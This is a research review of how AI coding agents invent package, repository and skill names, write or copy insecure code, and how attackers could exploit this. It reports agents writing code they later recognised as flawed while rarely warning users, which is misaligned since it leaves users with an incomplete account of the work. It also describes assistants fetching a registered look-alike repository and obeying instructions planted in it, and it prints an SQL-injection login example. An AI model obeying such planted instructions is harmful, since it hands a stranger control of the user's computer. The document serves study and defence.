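Agents also fetch things other than packages by name, such as GitHub repositories. A repository's address combines the owner's account name with the project's name. People often remember only the project's name, so when a developer asks an agent to copy a repository, the model may have to supply the owner's name.

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six models, 100 times each, for the command to copy each of 15 repositories. For ten popular repositories created in 2025, 92.4% of the answers were wrong, nearly always because the model gave the wrong owner. For five famous ones created between 2013 and 2018, only 0.9% were wrong. The likely reason is that most of the newer projects appeared after the models' training data ended. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a model and a recent repository, the model never gave the right answer.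 Of the answers about recent repositories, 27% named an owner that did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered that name.

These rates are much higher than the 4% or 5% for packages, but the test was also much harder. It used a few projects too new for most of the models to know, and the models could not search the web. A further test used Cursor's command-line agent, which can search. The agent searched in about two-thirds of the runs that produced an address, and 93.4% of those addresses were correct. In the runs without a search, 438 of 442 addresses were wrong.

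Whether an agent searches depends on the model, the application and the wording of the request. Given a plain instruction to copy a recent repository, Claude Opus 4.5 gave no wrong addresses in 155 usable runs in Cursor's agent. In the same application, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of runs and had an average error rate of 71.5%. Google's Gemini CLI searched in about 15% of runs, and 82% of the addresses it produced were wrong. The choice of application can therefore greatly change the risk.

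Spira and colleagues registered an owner name that most models wrongly gave in a repository's address, and placed test instructions in a repository under that name. Six coding assistants fetched the repository and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the test. In a similar test with skills, three personal assistants did so in 40% to 100% of trials. In a real attack, a stranger's code would run on the user's computer, and one popular name could give an attacker control of many computers at once. Each set-up had only 10 or 20 trials, and the coding assistants were tested on a single repository for which most models gave the same wrong owner. The results show that the attack can work, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

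Anthropic published the skill file format as a standard in December 2025, after most of today's tested models had finished training, and public catalogues now list well over a million skills. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked four models and eight agents to recommend skills in response to 15,000 prompts. Depending on the model or agent, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names it recommended appeared neither in the catalogues nor on GitHub. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate and named no skill for more than half of the prompts. Questions from developer forums produced a higher average rate (43.1%) than prompts written from the descriptions of existing skills (29.4%), partly because many forum questions have no matching skill.

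The totals in this paper are hard to reconcile. The counts of invented names for the 12 systems add up to about 18,300, but the paper reports only 5,669 distinct invented names, 92.8% of which were each produced by just one system. If both figures covered the same names, the 12 counts should add up to only about 6,200. Perhaps the smaller set passed a stricter check. The rates are best read as rough until someone explains the difference.

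Repetition of the same invented name matters more to an attacker than the overall rate of invention. Yuan and colleagues ran 500 of the prompts ten times each on seven of the systems. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name for a prompt, its most frequent invention appeared in an average of 7.8 of the ten runs. The open-weight models were much less consistent, at 1.5 to 2.0 runs. Across all seven systems, the 500 most frequent invented names accounted for 57% of recommendations for nonexistent skills.

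An attacker who registered 500 names would probably reach far fewer than 57% of victims, however. The experiment repeated each prompt ten times, so a name that came up once had nine more chances to be counted, while real users ask a far wider range of questions. The paper's figures for the full set of 15,000 prompts give a better idea. Those prompts produced 6,212 invented recommendations containing 5,669 different names, and the 410 names that more than one system produced made up 15.3% of the recommendations. At that rate, the 500 most common names would cover only about 17% of invented recommendations, which is still a lot for 500 free registrations.

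Yuan and colleagues also published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code often invented, then repeated the original request in an isolated environment. The agent recommended the skill and, when told to install it, found and installed the researchers' version. They describe their study as measuring the precondition for an attack. It remains unknown whether real users would install such recommended skills.

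### The campaign labelled "AI slopsquatting"

In August 2026, a criminal campaign seemed to provide the evidence that the experiments lacked. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described an attacker who published more than 700 packages in 48 hours, each of which downloaded more malware when a program imported it. The "slopsquatting" label spread quickly, and The Hacker News (2026), for example, quoted the researcher Paul McCarty's description of the packages.

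The original report makes a weaker claim than its headline. It says that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names", so a model may have invented the names, a program may have generated them at random, or somebody may have imitated existing ones. The report shows no prompt that led a model to produce any of the names, although this would be the obvious evidence for slopsquatting and easy to collect.

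A later analysis, Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026), counted 846 packages and found that many of their names combined a few recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (buy now, pay later), with other words. It attributed the number of packages to automation and did not mention names invented by AI.

CloudSEK (2026), another security company, traced the origins of 993 package names. At least 850 match the private package names of T-Bank, a Russian financial group formerly called Tinkoff, and only seven point to anything else. Some contain the names of internal services that are too specific to guess, so the attacker must have had a real list. The malware also checked for a server on the bank's internal network before contacting the attacker's own. OpenSourceMalware had noticed the same bank addresses and thought they might be connectivity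 checks or decoys. CloudSEK's reading, that the campaign was dependency confusion aimed at one company, explains both the addresses and the package names. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had succeeded.

Other records also show names taken from identifiable companies. OSV's *MAL-2026-12847* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, covers one of the campaign's packages, which has "tinkoff" in its name. OpenSourceMalware suspected that the campaign had grown out of an earlier one called Moika, and SafeDep (2026) reports that Moika's packages impersonated a cryptocurrency exchange and a payment tool from Sberbank, another Russian bank.

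None of these reports shows a model producing any of the names, and it is hard to see why a model would produce most of them. The attacker may have used a language model to write the packages or extend the list of names, which would make the attack AI-assisted. But slopsquatting requires a model to suggest the name to the victim.

An earlier campaign has a somewhat better claim to being called slopsquatting. In October 2025 the security company Koi discovered PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 malicious npm packages that stole developers' credentials and had more than 86,000 installs. The news site Red Hot Cyber says AI-invented names played a special role in it, but also that many of the packages posed as GitLab and Apache tools. Either a model or the attacker could have invented a plausible name for a GitLab tool. The 86,000 installs cover the whole campaign, so they aren't a count of slopsquatting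 victims.

### Is the threat mostly potential?

For packages, the evidence so far supports those who think it is. Nearly three years after Lanyado's test, these studies and reports identify no victim whose computer an attacker reached through a name a model had invented. Attackers have alternatives that depend less on luck. Whoever targeted T-Bank knew which names the bank's systems used, whereas a slopsquatter has to wait for a model to suggest the registered name to a stranger.

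The lack of known victims is weak evidence, though. Investigators who find a malicious package on a computer can usually identify it, but they may have no record of the conversation that led somebody to install it, and few would think to look for one. A campaign that used only a few invented names would also attract much less attention than one that published 700 packages in two days.

Using an agent may remove the person who would have noticed a suspicious package. A developer installing an unfamiliar package by hand might see that it has no documentation, no history and an unknown publisher, while an agent can install it in the middle of a long task and report only that the task is finished. But developers may not be so careful either. The huggingface-cli package was empty, yet it was downloaded 30,000 times in early 2024, before coding agents were common. If many of those downloads came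 from developers, they either did not look or were not put off by what they saw.

Agents can also be more careful than people, as the results with web search show. The most important factor is probably whether a person or program looks up the source before installing, which currently varies between applications. There is most reason to worry about agents with new repositories and skills, because the model can't recall the right name from training and the same agent may choose a skill, install it and follow its instructions. Web search is also less reliable in these cases. Yuan and colleagues still found high rates of invented skill names in systems with web search, because searching for a phrase that describes a common task returns many relevant pages without showing that a skill of that name exists.

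The registries could supply better evidence than download counts, because every attempt to install a nonexistent package sends them a request for its name. PyPI and npm could publish how often they receive requests for names that models are known to invent, and for equally plausible names that models don't invent. Comparing the two would give a direct estimate of how many installations an attacker could capture, without anyone having to register a package first.

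## What insecure patterns do tutorials and model-written code contain?

Insecure code usually works from the start, so nothing prompts the reader to look again, whereas an invented package name causes an error until somebody registers it. The most common faults are omissions, such as failing to check user input, keep passwords out of the source file or hide internal error messages from users. Human-written tutorials contained such code long before language models wrote any, and models still write it when a request doesn't mention security. Published estimates of how often recent models do so range from about one program in eight to nine in ten, mostly because the studies used different tasks and counted different things as weaknesses.

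### Flawed tutorials before language models

Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, ran six Google searches, such as "mysql tutorial" and "php search form", and checked the first five results of each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code. Six allowed SQL injection, and the other three allowed cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which a page displays a visitor's text without neutralising it, so an attacker's script can run in other people's browsers. The searches all concerned databases or user input in web pages, where such mistakes are easy to make, so nine in 30 is not a rate for tutorials in general.

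To look for the same flaws in real software, the researchers then turned the vulnerable code into search patterns that ignored variable names and literal text but kept the order of the operations and the path of the data. They found 820 matches in 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub and confirmed 117 vulnerabilities by hand. Eight were copies of code from one popular SQL tutorial. The other 109 only resemble tutorial code, and a match could be as short as two lines, which two programmers can easily write independently.

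One pattern taken from an SQL injection also matched a path traversal, where a program had put a visitor's text into a file name instead of a query. The two pieces of code do different jobs, but both join a visitor's text to the program's own text and pass the result to a function that uses it without checking it.

All eight copies were in projects with at most three GitHub stars. Projects with fewer than ten stars had about two of the confirmed vulnerabilities per thousand, while better-known projects had 0.3. Unruh and colleagues noticed that the better-known projects mostly used newer database interfaces, which resist the simple form of SQL injection.

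Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017). They collected code for encryption, secure connections and similar tasks from Android discussions on Stack Overflow, labelled part of it by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier marked 1,161 of 3,834 distinct snippets as insecure. The researchers then searched 1.3 million free Android apps for the same code and found at least one insecure snippet in 196,403 of them, or 15%.

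A single snippet, which appeared in 180,388 apps, accounts for most of that figure. It turns off the check of a server's identity, so an attacker who can intercept the connection can pose as the server. The remaining insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, 3.4% of the total.

Most of the matches were to code posted in questions, not answers. The questioners may have found it elsewhere, and Fischer and colleagues concede that their method can't prove where an app's code came from. They report that the snippets found in the most apps also had more views on the forum. Warnings from other users didn't visibly deter copying. The most widespread snippet had warnings under it, and snippets with warnings appeared in more apps than those without, probably because popular code attracts both copying and comments.

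*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six studies of Stack Overflow code on newer data, and the results changed significantly for four of them. Among Python questions that GitHub projects cite, the share with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%. The number of C and C++ snippets with weaknesses rose from 11,748 to 30,254, though part of that rise may be due to the replication's use of a newer scanner.

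The Android result was one of the two that held up, as far as anyone could check. Jallow and Bugiel couldn't rerun the original analysis because parts of its software no longer work. Instead, they found the posts behind 2,370 of the snippets and followed them to September 2023. Of the 687 snippets the original study had labelled insecure, nine had become secure in seven years. They suggest that few people have the expertise to notice and fix mistakes in encryption code. This doesn't show what today's apps contain, but an agent that opens one of the posts labelled insecure will usually find the code as insecure as it was in 2016.

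### What a teaching example leaves out

Tutorial writers leave out security measures that would distract from the lesson, often without saying so. The clearest example of how to query a database contains the query and very little else. A public website would also have to check who is making each request, reject malformed input, limit repeated attempts and keep the database password out of the source code. The example is harmless on the writer's own computer but becomes dangerous when somebody moves it to a public site.

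Short code also tends to rely on defaults. Fischer and colleagues found Java encryption examples of fewer than five lines that specified only "AES", a standard encryption method, and no other settings. Java then defaults to ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. A snippet that uses this mode appeared in 18,000 apps.

Gluing a visitor's text into a query, as in the earlier customer search, does even more harm on a login page. Suppose a tutorial looks up the visitor like this:

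```python
query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
         "' AND password = '" + password + "'")
user = db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

If the database finds a matching row, the visitor is logged in. Now an attacker enters `admin' --` as the name and leaves the password empty. The database receives:

```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'admin' --' AND password = ''
```

The apostrophe after "admin" ends the name, and two hyphens start a comment in SQL. The database therefore ignores the rest of the line, including the password check, and the attacker is logged in as the administrator. The safe form, called a parameterised query, again sends the visitor's text separately:

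```python
user = db.execute(
    "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?",
    (name, password)).fetchone()
```

The database now looks for a user whose name is literally `admin' --` and finds nobody.

As with the customer search, both versions pass an ordinary functional test. They accept the right password and reject a wrong one or an unknown name. They differ only on input that an honest visitor would hardly ever type, so a test reveals the flaw only if its author was already thinking about attacks.

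The second version is still poor code. It compares the typed password directly with the stored one, so the database must hold readable passwords (CWE-522), and it allows unlimited guesses. A tutorial on SQL injection could well print it as the corrected example, since the lesson is about the query. Someone who copies it to get a safe query will also copy the unsafe password storage.

Code written by language models resembles teaching code. The 2024 study *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* compared human and model solutions to tasks such as sorting algorithms, data structures and cryptographic routines. According to the study, the models' code was "bare-bones", lacked defensive checks, and crashed or hung more often than the human solutions on unexpected input. The comparison doesn't establish whether the models picked up this style from the many tutorials in their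 training data or were simply answering short requests with short code.

### How often models write insecure code

In an early study, *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) compared GPT-3.5's answers to security-related Java questions with those on Stack Overflow. They scanned both sets with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for known patterns of weakness. After they removed code that would not compile, 108 pairs of snippets remained. The model's snippets contained 248 vulnerabilities and the forum's 302, but a similar number of snippets had at least one, 87 from the model and 83 from the forum. In a pair-by-pair comparison, the difference was not statistically significant.

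The model's code and the forum's answers differed more in the kinds of mistakes they contained than in the number. Only a quarter of the distinct vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. The model wrote passwords or keys into the code more often (36 cases to 20), while one particular misuse of random number generators appeared only in the forum's answers (16 cases). The scan also checked for code-quality problems such as unused code, so not every "vulnerability" in the count is a security hole.

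*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of how the security of newer models' code has changed over time. The researchers asked 32 models from seven families to write the same 119 short functions, in five languages, without mentioning security. Each model wrote each function 100 times, and the researchers ran every program against ordinary tests and an attack. Among the newest flagship models, between 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of programs worked but failed the security test.

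OpenAI's share had been about 30% with GPT-4o in 2024. Google's share hardly changed, even though its later models wrote much more code that was secure, because they also wrote more working code overall. The proportion of programs that passed the ordinary tests rose from 69% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all seven families, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first flagship did. But the tasks are older than most of the models and may have been in their training data, which would exaggerate the progress.

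Models do worse on larger tasks. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues had 11 models write the server side of complete web applications. The 392 tasks combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. Even the leading models of the time rarely produced a program that was both correct and secure. According to a summary by Santos de Moura and colleagues, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that passed the functional tests.

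Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding recent test, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real vulnerabilities from existing projects, removed the vulnerable code, and had a coding agent rewrite it from a description of what the program should do, with no mention of security. Each vulnerability became three tasks, 450 in total, in which the agent had to replace only the affected functions, whole files, or a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

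Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but their code was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 wrote secure, working code most often, but it completed about 90% of the tasks and roughly seven in ten of those working programs were still vulnerable. For 56% of the tasks, no model wrote a secure solution.

In one of the failures, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imported archives of files in YAML, a text format for data. Its program read the files with the YAML library's default loader, which lets a file determine what kinds of Java object the program creates, a weakness an attacker can exploit. The attempt was otherwise thorough. The model wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug with damaged archives, and its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used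 the library's safe loader for the same job and passed all the tests.

These rates don't describe everyday programming, because Wu and colleagues chose most of their cases for difficulty, favouring large projects and vulnerabilities that took many lines to repair. Most of the cases also come from public projects, so the models may have seen the flawed code in training, which isn't possible when they write something new. Security specialists reviewed 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

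### Why scanners report even higher rates

The highest figures come from studies that scan the code without running it. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) uses ten partly finished Python programs from an earlier study, each built around a known weakness such as SQL injection or hard-coded credentials, and recreates them in JavaScript, Java and Go. Five models from 2025 completed each version ten times, producing 2,000 samples before any attempt to improve their security. The researchers scanned these with CodeQL and, for Go, a script of their own. The table gives the percentage of samples with at least one weakness.

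| Model | Python | JavaScript | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 90% | 87% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 83% | 76% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 52% | 89% | 73% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 65% | 84% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 90% | 70% | 40% |

The figures for JavaScript and Java are probably too high. The most common finding in both languages, at 44% and 43% of all findings, was that the code passed untrusted data to an outside library (CWE-20). In two of the paper's printed examples, this warning flags the line that passes the visitor's text to a parameterised query, which is the safe way to use that text in a query. One of the researchers checked every sample by hand for false alarms but evidently kept these.

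Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) are another common finding, and the flagged value is often a placeholder such as "your_mysql_password". The placeholder exposes no secret, but a developer or agent that follows the example will put a real password in its place in the source code.

*Broken by Default*, a 2026 study, gave seven models 500 prompts each and found that, on average, 55.8% of their answers contained vulnerable code. The rate was highest, at 87%, for integer arithmetic, where a number can be too large for the space reserved for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall rate, 48.4%, and GPT-4o the highest, 62.4%.

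Like the overall rates, rankings of programming languages depend on the tasks. In the table above, Go has the fewest weaknesses and JavaScript the most, but Wu and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with working and secure code for 27% of the JavaScript tasks and 14% of the Go tasks. C came first in their ranking, at 30%, whereas Santos de Moura and colleagues found it the most vulnerable language for 27 of 32 models. Almost all of the C tasks Wu and colleagues used were about memory errors, which models avoid fairly well, while Santos de Moura and colleagues left such tasks out of their comparison of languages. These results don't show that any one language is the safest choice for model-written code.

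### Which weaknesses persist

Models have largely learnt to avoid classic SQL injection. It made up only 7% of the weaknesses that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues found in Python and 3% in JavaScript, even though one of the ten programs specifically targets it. In a typical example, a registration page by GPT-4.1 parameterises its database query properly but hashes the stored passwords with SHA-256, which is so fast that an attacker who steals the database can try huge numbers of guesses. The page also has the database password in its source code and shows visitors the database's error message if something goes wrong. In Python, such revealing error messages (CWE-209) were the most common weakness, at 22% of the total.

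Wu and colleagues offer a plausible account of what models still miss. The agents did best on memory errors, producing working and secure code in 34% of attempts. That rate fell to 0.7% where the program had to withhold information, and to 2.4% where it had to refuse to fetch certain addresses supplied by a visitor (failing to refuse is a weakness called server-side request forgery). Checking that a list is long enough is part of writing a loop well, but deciding which data a page may reveal requires thinking about who will use the program and who might attack it, information that wasn't in the task description.

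It is somewhat unfair to fault a model for not following a policy that nobody has stated. But a developer who types a one-line request doesn't state the policy either, so the code will have the same gap, and anyone who copies it will be affected regardless of the cause.

Santos de Moura and colleagues found two much simpler weaknesses that persisted in nearly every model at nearly the highest possible rate. In log injection (CWE-117), a program writes a visitor's text to its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add a line that looks like a genuine entry. HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) is the same omission in the headers that a server sends to a browser. Removing the line breaks takes one step, and GPT-5 did so in more than half of its working programs for the headers, so a model can clearly do it. However, the evidence for any single weakness is thin, because several were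 tested on only one or two tasks.

Upgrading to a newer model can also bring a weakness back. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model of July 2026, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the study examined closely. In one task, older models from three companies used a plain text search, but their successors used a regular expression, a more flexible search pattern. An attacker can write a pattern that makes the search take an extremely long time and ties up the server.

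The study also found that the same model can write secure or insecure code depending on the library or the prompt. To verify a signed login token, Python's usual library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm. Only 4% of the working Python programs were insecure in this task, compared with 73% in Go. For YAML files, the Python prompt already imported an unsafe loader, and 80% of the working programs were insecure. None of the working JavaScript programs were insecure, as the JavaScript library was safe by default.

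Another prompt, for C and C++ programs that unpack archives, included an example extraction step that did not check where the files would go. The models reproduced the example, including the flaw. Tutorials contain this sort of import line and example, although writing a single function for a benchmark prompt is much simpler than choosing among many files and pages, as an agent does.

### What this implies for AI-written tutorials

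Nobody seems to have audited AI-written tutorials or blog posts directly for insecure code. The closest study, *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy et al., 2025), examined code that ChatGPT had written for real users. That code was often insecure, as was the code in earlier studies that used artificial prompts, and the users asked few questions about security. Prompts that don't mention security therefore seem to be a fair approximation of how people use these models.

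Model-written tutorials probably contain the same omissions unless whoever publishes them fixes the code first, because a request for an example login page is much like the researchers' prompt. Tutorials written by different models may even share some of these omissions, since code from nearly every model family fails to handle line breaks.

The percentages from these tests don't carry over to tutorials. Researchers choose tasks in which a security mistake is possible, while many tutorials cover tasks with little security risk, such as sorting a list or drawing a chart. Tutorial authors may also ask for a secure version, correct the code or add a warning in the text. But tutorial code could also be less secure than the test code, because an author may ask for the simplest possible example, which leaves out security checks.

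We also can't tell whether AI-written tutorials are less secure than human-written ones. Unruh and colleagues examined 30 PHP tutorials about a decade ago, and the model that Hamer and colleagues compared with Stack Overflow is long out of date. A new study could collect the pages that a search engine now returns for a fixed set of programming questions and test their code against attacks. Sorting the pages by author would be hard, because few writers disclose whether they used a model and many pages will combine human and AI writing.

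A count of flawed pages would also need to account for how often people and agents open each one. One tutorial was the source of all eight confirmed copies in the PHP projects, and one snippet appeared in more than 90% of the affected Android apps.

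## Do coding agents copy insecure code that they read?

Coding agents do copy insecure code from the repository they are working in, especially when that code does nearly the same job as the code they have to write. In the most careful experiment so far, Sun and colleagues gave five agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. On average, the agents' code was secure 35.4 percentage points less often when the existing code was insecure. The effect was only a few points when the existing code was unrelated to the task. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with web tutorials, so we can only infer how far these results apply to them.

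### The same task with different code nearby

In two settings, Sun and colleagues varied only the existing code and kept the task, the agent and the security test the same. They did this to separate the influence of nearby code from habits the agent learned in training.

In one, an agent writes the server side of a small web application, such as a service that stores text templates and fills them in. The 96 tasks cover 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. Neighbouring folders in the repository contain up to five finished applications, or none. The new application doesn't depend on these neighbours, and the basic prompt doesn't mention them, but each neighbour shares at least one possible type of weakness with the new application. Every neighbour has a secure and an insecure version, and both pass the same functional tests. The insecure versions have weaknesses such as SQL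 injection, path traversal and poorly protected passwords.

The other setting uses five established C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the XML library libxml2. The researchers picked 20 places with a known memory error, removed the code there and had agents rewrite it from a short description that did not mention the danger. Each place gives two tasks, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project follows a secure pattern and one in which it doesn't. There is no version without similar code, because the agent has to read the project to do this work.

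Both settings use working attacks to test security. A web application succeeds only if it passes the functional tests and withstands every attack in the test suite. A C or C++ project succeeds if it builds and doesn't crash on an input known to trigger the original error. Testing with attacks avoids the false alarms that inflate some scanner results, but it finds only the weaknesses that the attacks target. The C and C++ tasks also test functionality poorly, since code can build without working correctly.

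Claude Opus 5, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted both the web tasks and the C and C++ tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra attempted only the C and C++ tasks. Each agent attempted each of its web tasks three times and each of its C or C++ tasks five times for every version of the surrounding code.

### Two runs of one task

One task comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete a function that builds a file's path by adding two bytes to a fixed-size memory buffer. It searched the project and found a function that does the same thing for another type of card. In both runs, it wrote that it would apply that function's logic, then reproduced the function's code almost line for line.

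In the secure version of the project, the other function checks that there is room before it adds the two bytes:

```c
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)
```

In the secure version, the other function included a check. When the check fails, the function reports an error and stops. The agent copied the check along with everything else, and its code withstood the attack. In the insecure version, the other function had no check, so the agent's code had none either, and the test input crashed the program.

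The agent was no more responsible for the secure result than for the insecure one. It worked the same way both times, and nothing in the readable part of either transcript suggests that it considered the size of the buffer.

### How much the neighbours matter

The table shows how the share of secure, working code changed when the prompt mentioned neither security nor the existing code.

| Comparison | Average change, in percentage points | Range across agents |
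|---|---|---|
| Web applications: insecure neighbours instead of none | −3.4 | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Web applications: secure neighbours instead of none | +4.4 | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| Web applications: insecure neighbours instead of secure ones | −7.8 | about −5 to −12.5 |
| C and C++: insecure similar code instead of secure | −35.4 | −25.0 to −49.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap in the C and C++ tasks. It attempted each of the 20 tasks five times with each kind of nearby code, and 91 of its 100 implementations built and survived the attack when that code was secure, compared with 42 of 100 when it was insecure. Some of the failures may be attempts that didn't build or ran out of time.

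The 3.4-point fall in the web applications is much weaker evidence. Each agent wrote 288 applications per version, so the fall is about ten extra failures each, which chance could explain for any one agent. But all three agents did worse, and chance is much less likely to explain the 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours. When the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, five neighbours also had a larger effect than one in all three agents, whether that effect improved security or reduced it.

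The 3.4 and 35.4 points aren't directly comparable. The 3.4 points are the difference between having insecure neighbours and having none, while the 35.4 points are the difference between insecure and secure code, so the figure to compare with 35.4 is 7.8. We also can't tell how much of the 35.4 points is harm from the insecure code and how much is help from the secure code.

Even so, the gap is more than four times as large in C and C++. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because agents have to use the surrounding code in those tasks. They chose the 20 tasks from 804 known errors that were each fixed within a single function, using only the 253 for which an automated search found similar code elsewhere in the project. The result therefore describes places where an agent has similar code to copy, which may be a minority of the places where it writes code.

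The web applications are a better test of whether agents pick up a practice, because reproducing a nearly identical block takes little more than copying text. The effect there is real but modest, and it is limited to the type of weakness in the neighbouring code. When that code had a single weakness that could apply to the new application, that weakness tended to become more common in the new code, with the largest increases for badly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting. When the neighbouring code's weaknesses did not apply, the new application's security changed little and in no consistent direction, so reading insecure code does not seem to make an agent's code less secure in general.

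### What instructions change

Sun and colleagues repeated the tests with short instructions added to the prompt. One instruction asked the agent to explore the existing code and follow its structure and style. This ordinary, reasonable request made agents copy both good and bad patterns more. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points, while secure neighbouring code helped all three agents more than before. In C and C++, the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code widened for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points.

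Another instruction warned the agent to be careful with existing code and not to copy bugs from it. In the web tasks, this warning restored Claude Opus 5 to the level it reached without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents given the warning also gained less from secure neighbours than agents told to follow the existing style. They seem to have relied less on all existing code, without getting better at telling good examples from bad.

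A general reminder to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities did more for overall security. It improved the web applications substantially even without nearby code, and in C and C++ it raised the share of secure code in both versions of the project. But it did not eliminate the effect of insecure nearby code. With the reminder, all 100 of GPT-5.6 Sol's implementations succeeded when the nearby code was secure, so the agent was clearly able to write these functions securely, but only 68 succeeded when the nearby code was insecure.

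With either the warning about existing code or the reminder, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained in C and C++. The reminder narrowed the gap more for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, while the warning narrowed it more for the two OpenAI models.

### Whether the agents knew better

To see whether copied flaws meet the knowledge test, Sun and colleagues questioned three agents that had written vulnerable C or C++ code with insecure code nearby. In separate continuations of the conversation, they asked the agent to review its implementation for bugs and to explain why it had written the code that way. They counted a review only if it named the specific flaw, and an explanation only if it cited other code with a similar flaw as the model for the new code.

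| Agent | Named the flaw when asked for a review | Cited similarly flawed code as the reason | Warned the user unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

On average, the agents named the flaw in 69.9% of cases and attributed their choice to other code in 76.5%. The data on warnings come from a separate analysis in which language models classified the agents' final messages.

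For most of these flaws, the model had the relevant knowledge and wrote the vulnerable code anyway, which meets the knowledge test. In the other 30% or so, the model may not have had that knowledge. The samples are small, with at most 60 implementations per agent. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so the results don't show how often an agent would report the same bug in code that didn't have it. The agents rarely gave unprompted warnings, which could mean that they didn't notice the flaws while writing, or that they noticed them but left them out of the final message.

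The explanations are weaker evidence than the reviews. Anyone can check whether a flaw named in a review is in the code, but nobody can check in the same way why a model wrote a particular line. When the agent explains its code, both that code and the neighbouring code are still in its context, so it could notice the resemblance then and give it as the reason even if something else produced the code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's written reasoning can omit the real causes of its behaviour, so it gives more weight to experiments that change what the model sees.

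The agents' explanations are believable mainly because changing the neighbouring code changed the outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not take part in the follow-up questions, failed 58 times with insecure code nearby and nine times with secure code nearby. The difference of 49 is 84% of the 58 failures. That is not far from the 75% to 79% of cases in which the other agents cited existing code, although the two figures measure different things. The OpenSC transcripts add some support, because the agent named the function it was going to follow before it wrote the code.

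### When a search step supplies the example

In retrieval-augmented code generation, a search step selects the examples that the model reads. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how vulnerable examples affect the code that four models write. The examples came from a store of about 12,000 functions, searched either by meaning or by shared words. The table gives the share of output that was vulnerable when the store held only secure code and when it also held one vulnerable example relevant to the request.

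| Model | By meaning, sound only | By meaning, one flawed | By words, sound only | By words, one flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |

The two kinds of search gave different results mostly because the search by meaning found the flawed example more often. It put the example in the context for 38% of requests, while the search by words did so for only 5%. These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk once the model has a flawed example. GPT-4o's output was vulnerable 42% of the time overall. If it remained vulnerable 26% of the time when the example was sound, it must have been vulnerable about 68% of the time when the example was flawed. The same calculation gives about 79% for CodeLlama.

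Lin and colleagues also report that the output was vulnerable more often when the example was more similar to the request, rising from 28% in the lowest similarity band to 53% in the highest. This fits the large effect in C and C++. But the most similar examples were also flawed far more often than the least similar ones (42% against 8%), so similarity accounts for only part of the rise. The study used a language model to classify output as vulnerable or not, with about 80% accuracy. The individual rates are therefore approximate, but classification errors are unlikely to explain such large differences between conditions.

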